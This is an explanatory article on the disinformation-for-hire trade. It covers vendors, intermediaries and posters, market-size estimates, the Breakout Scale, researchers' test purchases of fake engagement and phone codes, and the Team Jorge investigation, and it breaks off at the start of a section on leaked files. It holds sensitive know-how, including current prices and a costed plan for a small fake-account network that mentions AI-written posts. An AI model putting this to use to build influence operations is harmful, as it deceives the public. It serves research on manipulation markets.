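# Disinformation for hire: how researchers study the firms that sell influence, and what AI changes

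## What disinformation for hire is and who takes part in it

Disinformation for hire is the sale of influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. A private firm, or sometimes a single contractor, runs the operation for paying customers, including politicians, governments and companies. Buyers and sellers have little reason to discuss their deals, so much of what outsiders know comes from researchers who dealt with the sellers directly.

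One such team, at the University of Cambridge, tried to register fake American profiles on Facebook using phone verifications, the text-message codes that a social network asks for before it opens a new account. The researchers bought these as ordinary customers from websites that sell them openly. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that 21% of the attempts worked with one large supplier and over 90% with another, a difference that only a buyer could have found and that arose largely because the two used different types of phone number. Recorded Future, a security company, had run a more ambitious test in 2019, when it hired vendors to promote and to smear a fictitious company.

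### What counts, and what does not

A disinformation-for-hire firm sells deceptive campaigns, which generally rely on fake accounts and fictitious identities. A representative of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave this definition to Canadian members of parliament in October 2024 (transcript on openparliament.ca). Meta has reported publicly on covert campaigns since 2017. In *Commercial Disinformation*, an explainer for the think tank ISD, Thomas and Reyes (2023) emphasize that the firm's motive is its fee, though the client may want to win an election.

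Disinformation for hire requires both a paying client and concealment, and most similar activities lack one of them. Lobbyists are also paid to change minds, but they argue openly on a client's behalf, and many countries list them in a public register. An ordinary public relations agency pitches stories to journalists who know who is calling. Whether the message is true matters less than the word "disinformation" suggests. Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for networks of accounts that work together while misleading people about who they are, applies whatever the accounts post. One network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential envoy to American readers, and Meta removed it because the operators hid who they were.

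Some firms run covert influence campaigns as well as ordinary advertising. Thomas and Reyes describe a 2019 investigation, published with the research group Bellingcat, that linked a covert campaign defending the Indonesian government's conduct in West Papua to InsightID, a marketing company in Jakarta. InsightID also ran advertising for clients in the K-pop business.

Some states run operations with their own staff rather than buying them. Tajikistan's education ministry has assigned trolling to teachers and university professors, according to *Industrialized Disinformation*, a University of Oxford survey (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021). Russian cases are harder to classify. The US Justice Department has tied Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, both to ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded, and to the Social Design Agency, an IT and public relations company.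 Meta found that Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network had outsourced work to the same contractor. Whether Doppelganger counts as a state operation or as disinformation for hire depends on which contract one looks at.

People who publish sensational falsehoods for advertising revenue fall outside the definition because they have no client. Thomas and Reyes call this business "disinformation as a product". Some of these publishers still act as suppliers, growing large accounts and then selling them to vendors.

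### The supply chain

Meta wrote in August 2026 that the operators it investigates "increasingly resemble markets rather than campaigns". Different people sell different parts of the work, and most seem to know little about the operation beyond the people they deal with directly.

The client wants a political or commercial result for its money, but it can mostly check only the vendor's output. Thomas and Reyes write that success depends on targets such as the number of posts, websites, followers or interactions. A vendor can hit all of these without changing anyone's views. Thomas and Reyes cite scholars at the Stanford Internet Observatory who argued that marketing firms might meet their quotas while government clients got less influence than they thought they had bought. A client may therefore know little about its own campaign, and one with a lot to lose may prefer not to know. EUvsDisinfo,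 the European Union's project on pro-Kremlin disinformation, lists deniability among the attractions for governments.

An intermediary is an agency or contractor that stands between client and vendor. Its service is to distance the client from the work and to provide access, since a foreign client can reach local voices through a broker without going to the country. The intermediary knows both sides, or at least the next person in each direction. Everyone further down the chain may know only the brief.

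Vendors sell whole campaigns, including personas (the invented identities behind fake accounts), pages that pose as local media, posts, and the likes and approving comments on those posts. Some also sell hacking and data leaks, according to EUvsDisinfo. One vendor can use the same network for several clients. In 2026 Meta reported that it had removed a network from Israel that included 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The network put out partisan content in Togo and Gabon, attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and ran anti-immigrant campaigns in France, Britain and Australia. Meta judged that the operators were likely working for several clients, but did not name the firm or any of the clients.

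The people who post work below the vendor. *Influence for Hire in Africa* (Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz, 2026) describes how they work around African elections, where campaigns rely more on real people than on automated accounts. A client issues a brief with objectives, audiences, a timeline and deliverables. Brokers send it to "mega-influencers", who have built large followings on sport, entertainment or everyday culture and can opt in or out. Those who accept use private WhatsApp or Telegram groups to give small tasks to ordinary users, the nano- and micro-influencers, such as liking or reposting particular posts or pushing a hashtag during a set period. The users send screenshots as proof of work. They are paid in mobile money or data credit, and the payment can be as little as a grocery voucher or a few US dollars.

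In this account, graduates and people without schooling alike take the work mainly because of unemployment and poverty, and mobile data is cheap enough in many countries that a small fee is worth having. Politics matters too. Many of the most skilled organisers learned their trade as volunteers in movements such as #EndSARS in Nigeria or the protests against Kenya's Finance Bill, and they still volunteer for causes they believe in while selling the same skills to clients. People paid small fees to post vary in how well they understand what they are part of, and some care more about the money than about what it supports.

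The account is plausible and detailed, but Cornelissen and colleagues offer it in an analysis paper, with no interviews, payment records or sample of campaigns. Two of them founded Murmur Intelligence, a data consultancy, and draw on their background in investigating such networks. The paper does not give the number of posters or a typical poster's earnings.

They describe the work as a legal source of income for many people, and warn that demonising those who do it could push it underground. *Disinformation-as-a-Service*, a paper in the bulletin of CEPOL, the European Union's police training agency, describes the same trade as a commodified criminal service, comparable to cybercrime for hire. Some of that disagreement probably comes from studying different parts of the trade. Reposting a hashtag for phone credit is very different from breaking into an opponent's email, though the same client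 may pay for both.

Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a network of 67 Facebook accounts and 70 Pages run by freelance social media managers in Mali, Nigeria, South Africa and other African countries, some of whom had profiles on the job site Upwork. They likely worked on behalf of people in Russia, and Meta believes they did not know this. Unlike for-hire firms, these freelancers often used their own authentic accounts, and when Meta removed one manager, the client soon found another.

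Suppliers of accounts and phone numbers sell to anyone, including scammers and people buying followers for vanity, and do not need to know a customer's purpose. The Cambridge team has tracked their prices on more than 500 platforms and published the analysis in *Science* as *Mapping the online manipulation economy*. Between July 2024 and July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but prices for Facebook and Instagram had no such link to elections. The researchers attribute the difference to the phone numbers displayed on Telegram and WhatsApp accounts, since anyone posing as a local needs a local number. The increases are consistent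 with a surge in demand from influence operations, but buyers cannot be identified from prices, and the researchers present the connection only as a suggestion.

Accounts with a posting history are sold as a separate product. Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes one case in a chapter of Jackson and Smith's *What It Takes to Investigate Influence Operations* (2022). He and his colleagues studied 940 accounts that Twitter had linked to the Chinese government in 2019. Some had earlier advertised Indonesian IT support or adult services, then switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. The team hypothesized that a proxy for the government had bought them on the influence-for-hire market. Meta reported in 2026 that an operation in Pakistan had mass-produced about 575,000 accounts, most of them dormant, and assessed that the makers were likely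 stockpiling them to use once they had aged. Meta classified the case as fraud and did not connect these accounts to any influence operation.

The last link in the chain is the platform, which sells advertising. Bradshaw and colleagues note that Facebook reported almost $10 million of political advertising by government and party operators between January 2019 and November 2020. A platform can see logins, payments and posting patterns that nobody else can, but it can't see the contract behind them. In the case of the African freelancers, Meta noticed that separate people were running identical or nearly identical advertisements, often within two days of each other, and inferred that someone was issuing central instructions through a channel outside its services.

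### How large the trade is

Max Hoppenstedt, a journalist at *Der Spiegel* who has investigated social media manipulation, told the magazine D+C that it had for years been a shadow industry that drew little attention, and that nobody knows how many companies worldwide are in it.

In the most often repeated count, from Oxford, Bradshaw and colleagues found more than 65 firms offering such services since 2018 and almost $60 million in spending on them since 2009, though they suspected the true spending was much higher. They found private firms working for political actors in nine countries in 2017, 21 in 2018, 25 in 2019 and 48 in 2020. These figures are six years old and include only activity that had become public. The team searched news archives with a fixed list of keywords, graded the articles for credibility, read the wider literature, and wrote country studies that experts checked. For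 many countries they could draw only on English-language reporting. The rise from nine countries to 48 therefore mixes growth in the trade with growth in journalism about it, and the two cannot be separated using the published totals. The survey also covers only governments and parties, so a vendor whose clients were all companies would not appear.

Oxford's own publications differ on what the figure of 48 counts. In the full text it is a number of countries, and in the web summary it is a number of instances of companies at work. Thomas and Reyes take it as the number of countries from which firms operated, but the full text's passage on private firms is about countries where state actors worked with them. The last two are different quantities, because one firm can work for governments in several countries.

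The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, a website whose compiler is unnamed, is a newer but narrower tally, based on 71 of Meta's reports from April 2018 to the end of 2025. It lists 214 operations and 182 entities behind them, of which 43 are public relations or marketing firms. That is just under a quarter, or about a third if the 50 unattributed entries are excluded. The count is consistent with the "dozens" of for-hire firms that Meta's representative mentioned in Canada. The dashboard includes only operations that Meta caught, removed and chose to publish, so its lower count than Oxford's 65 firms doesn't show that the market shrank. Its figures also need careful handling, because it lists Serbian and Bolivian operations from late 2022 twice each, with different spending figures, and its $22.7 million total covers advertising but not the vendors' fees.

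As of August 2026, Meta reports that the covert networks it has disrupted targeted at least 135 countries and originated in 81. These totals include networks that states run themselves, so they provide context for the commercial trade but don't measure it.

### The Breakout Scale

Counting firms does not measure how far their campaigns spread, so investigators often use the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, then at the analysis firm Graphika, proposed this six-category measure in 2020 in *The Breakout Scale*, a paper for the Brookings Institution. The categories are based on two observable factors, how many communities see an operation's content and how many platforms it appears on. A community is a group of like-minded people who share a source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Nimmo explained the categories again, with examples, in his chapter of Jackson and Smith's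 collection.

| Category | How far the operation has got | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repost each other and that no one else reposts |
| Two | Several platforms without leaving its own community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly to silence |
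| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation whose content influencers in four places picked up in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat its content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or others with large followings repeat it | Jeremy Corbyn, then Britain's opposition leader, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
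| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens to cause, a direct effect on events or policy | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by the Indian Chronicles operation |

Category Five ranks above Category Four because a candidate who repeats a claim gets it covered by many outlets at once, and a pop star carries it to people who may not follow the news. In the 2020 version, a call for violence was enough to reach the top category, but in the 2022 version Nimmo required a specific and detailed threat from someone who appeared able to carry it out.

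An operation's category can change over time. Nimmo compares a long campaign to a storm with gusts and lulls, and Secondary Infektion, usually a Category Two, reached Category Five only after Corbyn used documents that came from it. The scale does not measure effect. An operation cannot influence people who never see it, so low reach indicates failure, but high reach shows only that success was possible.

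The scale does not always suit commercial campaigns. A vendor with a quota of posts can fulfil its contract without leaving Category One. Paid influencers of the kind Cornelissen and colleagues describe are hard to place. If a client hires someone with a million followers, a researcher could score the campaign as a Five on its first day. Counting the influencer as part of the operation, and waiting until somebody unpaid repeats the message before raising the score, seems closer to the scale's purpose. But Nimmo's definitions leave this open, and an outside investigator often cannot tell who was paid.

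Campaigns that never seek a large audience pose a different difficulty. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) discusses a case the AI company Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a vendor used fake personas to push clients' political narratives. Anthropic suggested measuring relationship building and community integration in such work, as well as virality. A persona that spent months becoming a trusted member of one group would stay in Category One the whole time.

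### Where researchers meet operators

What researchers can learn about an operator depends a good deal on how they encounter it. Those who buy the service, as the Cambridge team did with its phone codes, can count what arrives and learn about quality and price, but not about other buyers. Those who pose as clients, like the undercover reporters who met the Israeli contractors known as Team Jorge, hear the sales pitch, but have to remember that a vendor seeking a contract has an incentive to exaggerate. Investigators who work from account data and web domains may never communicate with the people they study.

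Some researchers encounter operators without looking for them, because operators imitate researchers or approach them. Meta's 2026 report describes a Russian campaign that ran loaded opinion surveys in Moldova under the name of a fake research institute, then advertised the results as statistics. The think tank GLOBSEC had spotted the institute before Meta did.

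## What researchers learned by buying from vendors

Test purchases range from whole smear campaigns costing thousands of dollars to single phone codes costing a few cents. In each case, the researcher pays a vendor and records what arrives.

### An invented company, praised and smeared

In 2019 Insikt Group, the research unit of Recorded Future, invented a company in a Western country and hired one vendor to praise it and another to attack it. The analysts found both vendors on Russian-language underground forums, according to Recorded Future's *The Price of Influence*, which uses the code names "Tyrell Corporation" for the company and "Raskolnikov" and "Doctor Zhivago" for the vendors. The analysts approached Raskolnikov as a business owner who wanted press coverage for a new firm. Under a separate alias, they told Doctor Zhivago that they had a grudge against a competitor.

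Raskolnikov charged $1,850. The vendor opened accounts for the company on several social networks, gathered just over 100 followers for each, and wrote two articles with nearly identical content. The analysts sent the drafts back several times because the English was poor. Within two weeks both articles were online, one in a minor outlet and the other in one that had published a newspaper for nearly a century.

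Doctor Zhivago charged $4,200 for its campaign. The articles accused the company of manipulating employees by putting them in compromising situations, but stopped short of alleging a crime. Older accounts posted links to the articles, and newer accounts reposted the links and befriended people in the company's supposed home country. Doctor Zhivago told the analysts that such a campaign usually takes a few thousand accounts, because platforms ban some of them. It had predicted that the campaign would need a month or two to take full effect. The analysts launched both campaigns in less than a month, for $6,050 in all.

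The vendors also sold the parts of a campaign separately. *Trolls for hire*, Popken's report for NBC News, lists $8 for a social media post, $100 for ten comments and $65 for contacting a media outlet. Raskolnikov's prices for placing an article ranged from $180 for an obscure website to $49,440 for the *Financial Times*.

That last figure is only an asking price. Roberts (2019), in the *Fortune* article *Disinformation for Hire*, examined the four articles the vendors did place, all in lower-tier publications. One carried a "sponsored" label, which suggests that the vendor had bought space from the outlet's commercial staff. When the analysts asked for proof of access to the expensive titles, the vendors refused, citing client confidentiality. Reuters, which Doctor Zhivago listed at $8,360, told Roberts that it has stringent practices to keep misinformation out, and *Wallpaper\** said it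 had no reason to believe the vendors had planted anything there.

Six websites appear on both lists, and Doctor Zhivago asked between 2.2 and 2.6 times as much as Raskolnikov for each of them. The ratio is nearly the same for five of the six, so the gap seems more likely to come from two resellers adding different margins to one wholesale price than from smears costing more to place than praise.

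Jigsaw, a company owned by Google's parent, had made a smaller purchase the year before. According to Axios' *Google sibling company Jigsaw purchased a Russian troll campaign* (2019), which draws on reporting by *Wired*, Jigsaw built a website called "Down With Stalin" and paid a firm named SEOTweet $250 for a two-week campaign to discredit it. The money bought 730 tweets from 25 accounts and 100 forum posts, or about 30 cents an item. Many of the tweets took a pro-Putin line that Jigsaw had not asked for, apparently because the vendor assumed the job was about Russian politics.

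Both of Recorded Future's vendors struggled with English, a problem that a language model now solves for almost nothing. In late 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write posts that commercial software then published on seven platforms with no human step after the set-up (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). Much stronger models are available today. Fake engagement has also become cheaper since these purchases, and platforms remove more of it. Better text does not lower the price of space in a real newspaper, though the 2019 placement prices are now seven years old.

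### Likes, comments and views by the basket

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues work for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a research body that NATO accredits but does not command. The centre has run versions of the same test since 2019. Its team opens its own accounts, publishes harmless posts, and buys likes, comments, views and shares for them from commercial vendors. It records which accounts deliver the engagement and checks four weeks later how much of it is still online. It also reports a sample of the fake accounts to see whether the platform acts.

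For the first edition, *Falling Behind*, Bay and Fredheim (2019) spent €300 with 16 vendors, 11 of them Russian, and received about 54,000 interactions, including 3,530 comments. Four in five were still online after four weeks. In the newest round, from September to November 2025, the team bought engagement on 126 posts across seven platforms from ten vendors. For €252 they received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, all from 30,011 fake accounts. That is roughly five times as many comments as in 2019, for less money. The €252 figure is slightly uncertain, because the team also gives it as the cost of a separate advertising test whose two parts add up to €251.

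Prices varied widely between platforms. A ready-made fake account cost under one euro cent on Instagram, 1.3 cents on X, 8.6 cents on Facebook and 71.5 cents on VKontakte, a Russian social network. Ten euros bought 156,000 fake views on X.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed within five weeks, 2025 | Engagement still online after four weeks, 2024 | Engagement still online after four weeks, 2025 |
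|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 99% | 70% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| TikTok | 4% | almost 100% | 68% or 83% |
| Instagram | 22% | 99% | 84% |
| Bluesky | 55% | not tested | 100% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give one 2025 figure for TikTok in their text and another in their table. Across the six platforms that both editions tested, the simple average of what stayed online fell from 89% to either 67% or 69%, depending on which TikTok figure is right.

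The headline removal rate for fake accounts, 50.4%, is an unweighted average across seven platforms. Without VKontakte, which deleted nearly all of them, the average is 43%. Removing an account also doesn't always remove the engagement it produced. On VKontakte 70% of the engagement stayed up, and on Bluesky all of it did.

Vendors also delivered more slowly, completing about 76.5% of the order within 72 hours, compared with 96% in 2024. The team sees this as a sign of better platform defences. Reporting fake accounts still achieved little; no platform removed more than a quarter of those the researchers reported.

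The 2025 edition added paid advertising. The team bought ready-made advertising accounts for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube, set one up by hand for X, and spent €130 on advertisements that drew 206,234 views. It then spent another €121 on fake comments for the advertisements. The team received more than three times as many comments as it had ordered on Instagram, and none on TikTok.

### What a phone code costs

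Almost all of these services depend on accounts, and therefore on phone verification codes. The Cambridge team tracks the prices of these codes in a public index. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, the peer-reviewed paper behind the index, appeared in December 2025 with Anton Dek as lead author.

According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the team identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and examined the top ten more closely. It chose five that publish both prices and stock through automated feeds, and a script collects the figures daily. Each price in the index is an average weighted by the number of codes in stock.

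Prices vary more between countries than between most platforms. Japan's average is about 60 times Russia's. By platform, the University of Cambridge lists a worldwide average of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and $0.12 for Amazon. Telegram and WhatsApp cost much more, at $0.89 and $1.02. The team found that prices for these two apps rose before elections. This probably reflects higher demand, but prices can also rise because supply falls, for instance if phone companies tighten the sale of SIM cards before a vote. The team looked at stock as well as price, which can help separate the two explanations.

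The team's test purchases exposed a weakness in the index, which averages good and bad codes together. If a code costs $0.26 but works only one time in five, each working code costs over a dollar unless the vendor refunds failures. The team suspects one of its five vendors of reselling other vendors' codes and another of supplying virtual numbers, which many platforms now block.

The Cambridge and Riga figures are also not fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it would be from unconnected projects. Dek co-wrote the NATO centre's 2020 edition. Trementum, a research firm, made the centre's purchases in 2024 and 2025 and helped to develop the index. The centre's newest edition also takes its phone-code prices from Cambridge.

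### Pricing a small network

These prices let us estimate what a modest operation costs. Suppose a vendor wants 200 Facebook accounts posing as Americans, each posting once a day for five weeks, for a total of 7,000 posts. It also wants as much fake engagement as the NATO centre bought and two articles in minor outlets.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 200, plus 78 to replace the 39% that Facebook removed in the 2025 test; $0.26 a code, nine in ten working | $80 |
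| Posts written by people | 7,000, at Jigsaw's 30 cents or Recorded Future's $8 | $2,100 to $56,000 |
| Posts written by AI | 7,000, at an assumed one cent | $70 |
| Fake engagement | The NATO centre's order of €252 | about $290 |
| Two placed articles | $600 each, from the 2019 lists | $1,200 |

Generating a post with AI probably costs less than one cent. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 buys thousands of AI-generated images, and a short paragraph of text costs less to generate than an image.

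With human writers, the network costs at least $3,670, and the writing makes up more than half of the bill even at Jigsaw's price. With AI, it costs about $1,640, and the two articles account for nearly three quarters of that. Without the articles, the total drops to $440 and fake engagement becomes the largest item. The real saving is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the 30 cents and the $8 also covered the use of the vendor's accounts.

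The cost of accounts depends mostly on their quality. Verification would cost about $340 instead of $80 with the supplier whose codes worked only 21% of the time. Bay, Dek and colleagues (2020) write in *Social Media Manipulation 2020* that elaborate accounts with a long and believable history can cost several hundred dollars each and often stay online for years. Ten of them at $300 would cost $3,000, more than everything else in the AI version combined. So once the text is nearly free, most of the money goes on things that already look trustworthy, such as a newspaper's pages or an old account.

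The table also leaves out labour, which the price lists do not list separately. Someone has to set up the accounts, replace the banned ones and deal with the client. At any monthly wage above $1,200, labour would be the largest item.

Multiplying the price of a code by the number of accounts can also overstate the cost, because one phone number can often verify several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) works out the difference. If a number costs K and can support m accounts, and each account costs a further c, then g accounts cost g(K + c) with separate numbers and K⌈g/m⌉ + gc with shared ones, where the brackets mean rounding up. If each number can serve five accounts, the 278 accounts in the table need 56 numbers.

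Using published phone-verification prices, Maleki and colleagues find that per-account estimates overstate the true cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. That would lower the $80 to between $19 and $50 without changing the order of the items. A customer who buys single codes would not get the saving, which goes to whoever controls the phone numbers, but it probably helps explain how vendors can sell codes for eight cents. Dek told the university that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so a vendor recovers its cost on popular apps and profits from the rest.

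### What a purchase leaves out

These tests could show what the money bought and how fast it arrived, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Popken points out that nobody was following or discussing Recorded Future's invented company, so there was no real conversation to measure. He adds that activity about a fictitious firm is less likely to attract moderators' attention. The NATO centre's posts had no natural audience either.

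The same feature makes the detection results harder to interpret, because platforms might catch manipulation more readily when it touches a live political argument and annoyed users report it. Bay and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They answer that the platforms' rules forbid inauthentic behaviour whatever the content, and that they wanted to test the platforms' own detection without help from the public. That answer is fair for likes and followers but weaker for comments, where content matters more.

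The small scale of the tests is another difficulty. For the 2024 edition, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) spent only €58 on 44 posts, and thought the test had probably escaped notice because it was small. A client's much larger order might fare worse. Vendors also replace fake engagement that platforms remove. In 2020 Facebook sometimes removed as much as 90% of the fake views before the vendors restored them, so a count after four weeks partly measures how diligently a vendor refills an order. From 2020 the centre also deliberately picked vendors it considered reliable, so the results show how platforms perform against competent sellers but provide little evidence about the average one.

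Researchers can partly see who else uses a vendor, because the accounts that deliver their order also work for other customers. In 2019 Bay and Fredheim found purchased engagement on 721 political pages, most of them outside the West, and on 52 official government pages. They judged, though, that over 90% of bought engagement serves commercial purposes. In 2025 Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the accounts that delivered their order were also promoting praise of China's military on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok.

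The pages that fake accounts engage with are not necessarily the vendor's clients. Anyone can buy likes for anyone else, and fake accounts may also follow popular pages just to look ordinary. In the NATO centre's own work, Bay and colleagues bought engagement from Russian vendors for posts by two US senators, Chuck Grassley and Chris Murphy, a week before the 2020 American election. An outsider who traced those accounts would have found Russian bots promoting a Republican and a Democrat, and could not have guessed that researchers in Riga had paid for it.

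The 2025 team paid vendors in cryptocurrency, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace ten of the payments. It could reliably trace four. The other six went into payment services that pool many customers' money. One address, which the analysts tied to a vendor they label RU1 and believe to be in Russia, had received about $265,000 since September 2023. Its traffic was heavy in 2024, a year of many elections, and much lower afterwards. Another address, linked to a vendor labelled UK2, had received about $124,000. These figures are partial, since a vendor can create new addresses at any time. They show that the vendors have a lot of other business but don't identify the customers.

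The baskets also come from the cheap end of the trade. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts and contributed to the 2025 edition, describes newer accounts that reply to posts by journalists and influencers with comments that suit the conversation, instead of liking each other's posts. A test that counts bought likes would miss most of what these accounts do.

### Objections to buying

Researchers who buy from vendors give money to the people they are studying. Engadget (2019) reported that critics objected to Jigsaw paying a Russian troll and prompting posts in support of a genocidal dictator, and that some feared Russia would present the campaign as Google meddling in its politics. Axios made a similar point about an American firm interfering in Russian affairs while the United States objects to such interference. Jigsaw had tried to limit the damage by choosing the least consequential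 issue it could find and keeping the campaign small.

The sums researchers pay are trivial for the vendors. The NATO centre's ten cryptocurrency payments came to about $230, while the RU1 address alone took in around $10,000 a month. Control is the harder problem, because a vendor can add its own politics to the job, as SEOTweet did.

Real people may also come across the material. Recorded Future's analysts saw what looked like genuine users asking questions on the invented company's pages, and Doctor Zhivago's accounts befriended real citizens. The analysts avoided criminal allegations and turned down an offer to report the company to the police for human trafficking. But the articles were still online when Roberts wrote about them, and Recorded Future asked him not to name the outlets, to protect its undercover analysts. The newspaper's readers therefore had no way to learn which story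 was invented.

The NATO centre has been more careful on this point. It mostly buys engagement for its own accounts, and the comments it bought in 2019 were simple, such as "Hello!" and "Thank you!". The New York Times (2019) reported that the first test also included posts by the European politicians Margrethe Vestager and Věra Jourová; Bay and Fredheim write that they used only neutral posts at least six months old. For the 2020 test, NATO StratCom COE says that both senators agreed in advance. Bay and colleagues also considered buying manipulation for political content, which would have been more realistic, but concluded that it would be hard to justify ethically.

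The 2025 advertising test was less consistent with this caution. The team bought only the comments and expected the advertisements to attract views naturally, so most of the 206,234 views probably came from real users who were shown AI-generated posts by fake advertisers. The content was not political, but no earlier edition seems to have shown its material to so many people.

Platforms object to being deceived. In 2018 researchers from the Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog group, posed as Russian trolls and bought advertisements from Google. In a response quoted by BuzzFeed News, Google called the exercise a stunt by an American competitor and suggested that Oracle and its "astroturf groups" work with Google instead. An Oracle executive said the company had known nothing about the research. Tech Transparency Project's *How to Sow Discord Using Google and $100 (or 6,800 rubles)*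 reports that the researchers did not try to make the advertisements look legitimate and aimed them at known Russian troll sites.

Bay and Fredheim defend the method by arguing that platforms do not share the data outsiders need to check their claims. Working with a platform in advance would also spoil the test, since the platform could watch for it. The NATO centre contacts the platforms once it has results. Meta and TikTok discussed the findings in 2024, but only TikTok replied in 2025. TikTok removed the fake activity on the posts the researchers had sent it and left the rest.

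## What undercover meetings and leaked files reveal

Researchers can afford test purchases only at the cheap end of the market. One Israeli vendor quoted €15 million for a presidential campaign, which is more than any newsroom would pay for a test. To study work on this scale, reporters have posed as clients and listened to sales pitches without buying, or have relied on files leaked by insiders. Both methods reveal prices, plans and internal arguments that a purchase would not. But most of this material is a vendor's own account of its work, intended to impress its audience.

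### Team Jorge

In the summer of 2022, a Radio France reporter told a man called "Jorge" that he represented an African leader who wanted to postpone or cancel an election. Reporters from the Israeli outlets TheMarker and Haaretz soon joined him. All three belonged to Story Killers, an investigation by more than 100 journalists into the disinformation trade. Andrzejewski (2023) recounts in *Team Jorge* that they had to go through a series of intermediaries to reach Jorge, including former intelligence officers and communications consultants. The strategy director of a large Israeli lobbying firm took part in one of the meetings that led to Jorge. The director says he never had a business relationship with Jorge and knew of no illegal activity.

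Three meetings took place online. The fourth was in December 2022 at an office in Modi'in, Israel, where the reporters first saw Jorge's face. He was Tal Hanan, a former explosives specialist in the Israeli special forces who runs a security company. An old email supported the identification. In 2015 the head of Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that later closed amid a scandal over Facebook data, had asked a colleague for Jorge's surname and company name, and she supplied both. Hanan denies any wrongdoing.

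OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists that took part in the project, writes in *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* that the reporters hinted they had a client in Chad. Hanan said he usually charged €15 million for a presidential campaign but would do this one, with the vote two months away, for at least €6 million. His team suggested moving the money through a French non-governmental organisation, a law firm in Dubai or Islamic schools.

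These were asking prices, and the reporters never signed a contract. In 2017, Cambridge Analytica's parent company had turned down Hanan's initial offer of work in Kenya because of the price. In a 2015 brochure, he had asked Cambridge Analytica for $160,000, plus $40,000 for travel. Andrzejewski contrasts that with the €6 million, but the two figures are hard to compare because the brochure price covered only eight weeks of research and preparation.

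Hanan spent much of the meetings on demonstrations, and the reporters then checked what they could.

| What the team showed or claimed | What the reporters could establish |
|---|---|
| Control of the Telegram account of Dennis Itumbi, a strategist for William Ruto in Kenya's 2022 presidential election | Hanan sent one of Itumbi's contacts a message reading "11", then deleted it only on his own side. The recipient still had it |
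| Access to the Gmail account of Mozambique's agriculture minister | The minister confirmed that the address and contents appeared to be his |
| More than 30,000 automated profiles, run through software called AIMS | They found over 1,700 Twitter accounts connected to 21 campaigns |
| A story placed on the French channel BFM TV | The channel had broadcast it, and suspended the presenter. A lobbyist confirmed working on the subject but would not name his client |
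| A cyberattack during Catalonia's 2014 referendum | Spanish investigators had no evidence of Hanan's involvement but called it plausible |
| 33 presidential-level campaigns, 27 of them successful | They saw signs of meddling in at least two elections. Hanan gave no details of his clients |

The reporters found the team's Twitter accounts by asking Hanan to make a hashtag trend. They suggested #RIP_Emmanuel, based on a false rumour that an emu who had become an internet star that summer had died. They then traced the accounts that spread it to other campaigns on almost every continent. The exercise was much like a test purchase without the payment, and it shared one of that method's faults, since the reporters had to spread a falsehood to run it, though they later told the emu's owner.

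The 1,700 accounts do not disprove the figure of 30,000, which covered Facebook, Instagram and other sites as well as Twitter. But the team also said that one operator could run 300 profiles and that it employed about 100 people. At that rate, running all 30,000 profiles at once would take its entire staff, including the hackers.

Team Jorge's boast about elections is harder to test, and the two cases that outsiders know most about do not support it. In Kenya the hacking was real, but the hacked accounts belonged to Ruto's side, and Ruto won. OCCRP writes that Team Jorge appeared to get involved in the campaign of his rival, Raila Odinga, but could not establish who had hired it. Andrzejewski adds that there is no definitive proof that the group was behind attempts to manipulate the election. If Odinga's side was the client, Team Jorge's best-documented campaign failed.

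The reporters hired no one for the Chad job, and their conversations with Hanan about it ended in August 2022. Chad's authorities still delayed the election for two years. If the reporters had been real clients, Hanan could have claimed the delay as a success without having done anything to cause it.

Even a true record of 27 wins in 33 campaigns would prove little about whether Hanan's work had any effect. If his clients had even chances without his help, they would win 16.5 of those races on average, and 27 would be remarkable. If they had an 80% chance, the expected number would be 26.4, close to Hanan's figure. Candidates who can find €15 million for covert work are probably stronger than average, and many will already be in office.

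### The files of "the Company"

In undercover meetings, a firm's staff may exaggerate to impress a stranger. Leaked files avoid that problem, but the people who wrote them were often trying to impress a superior.

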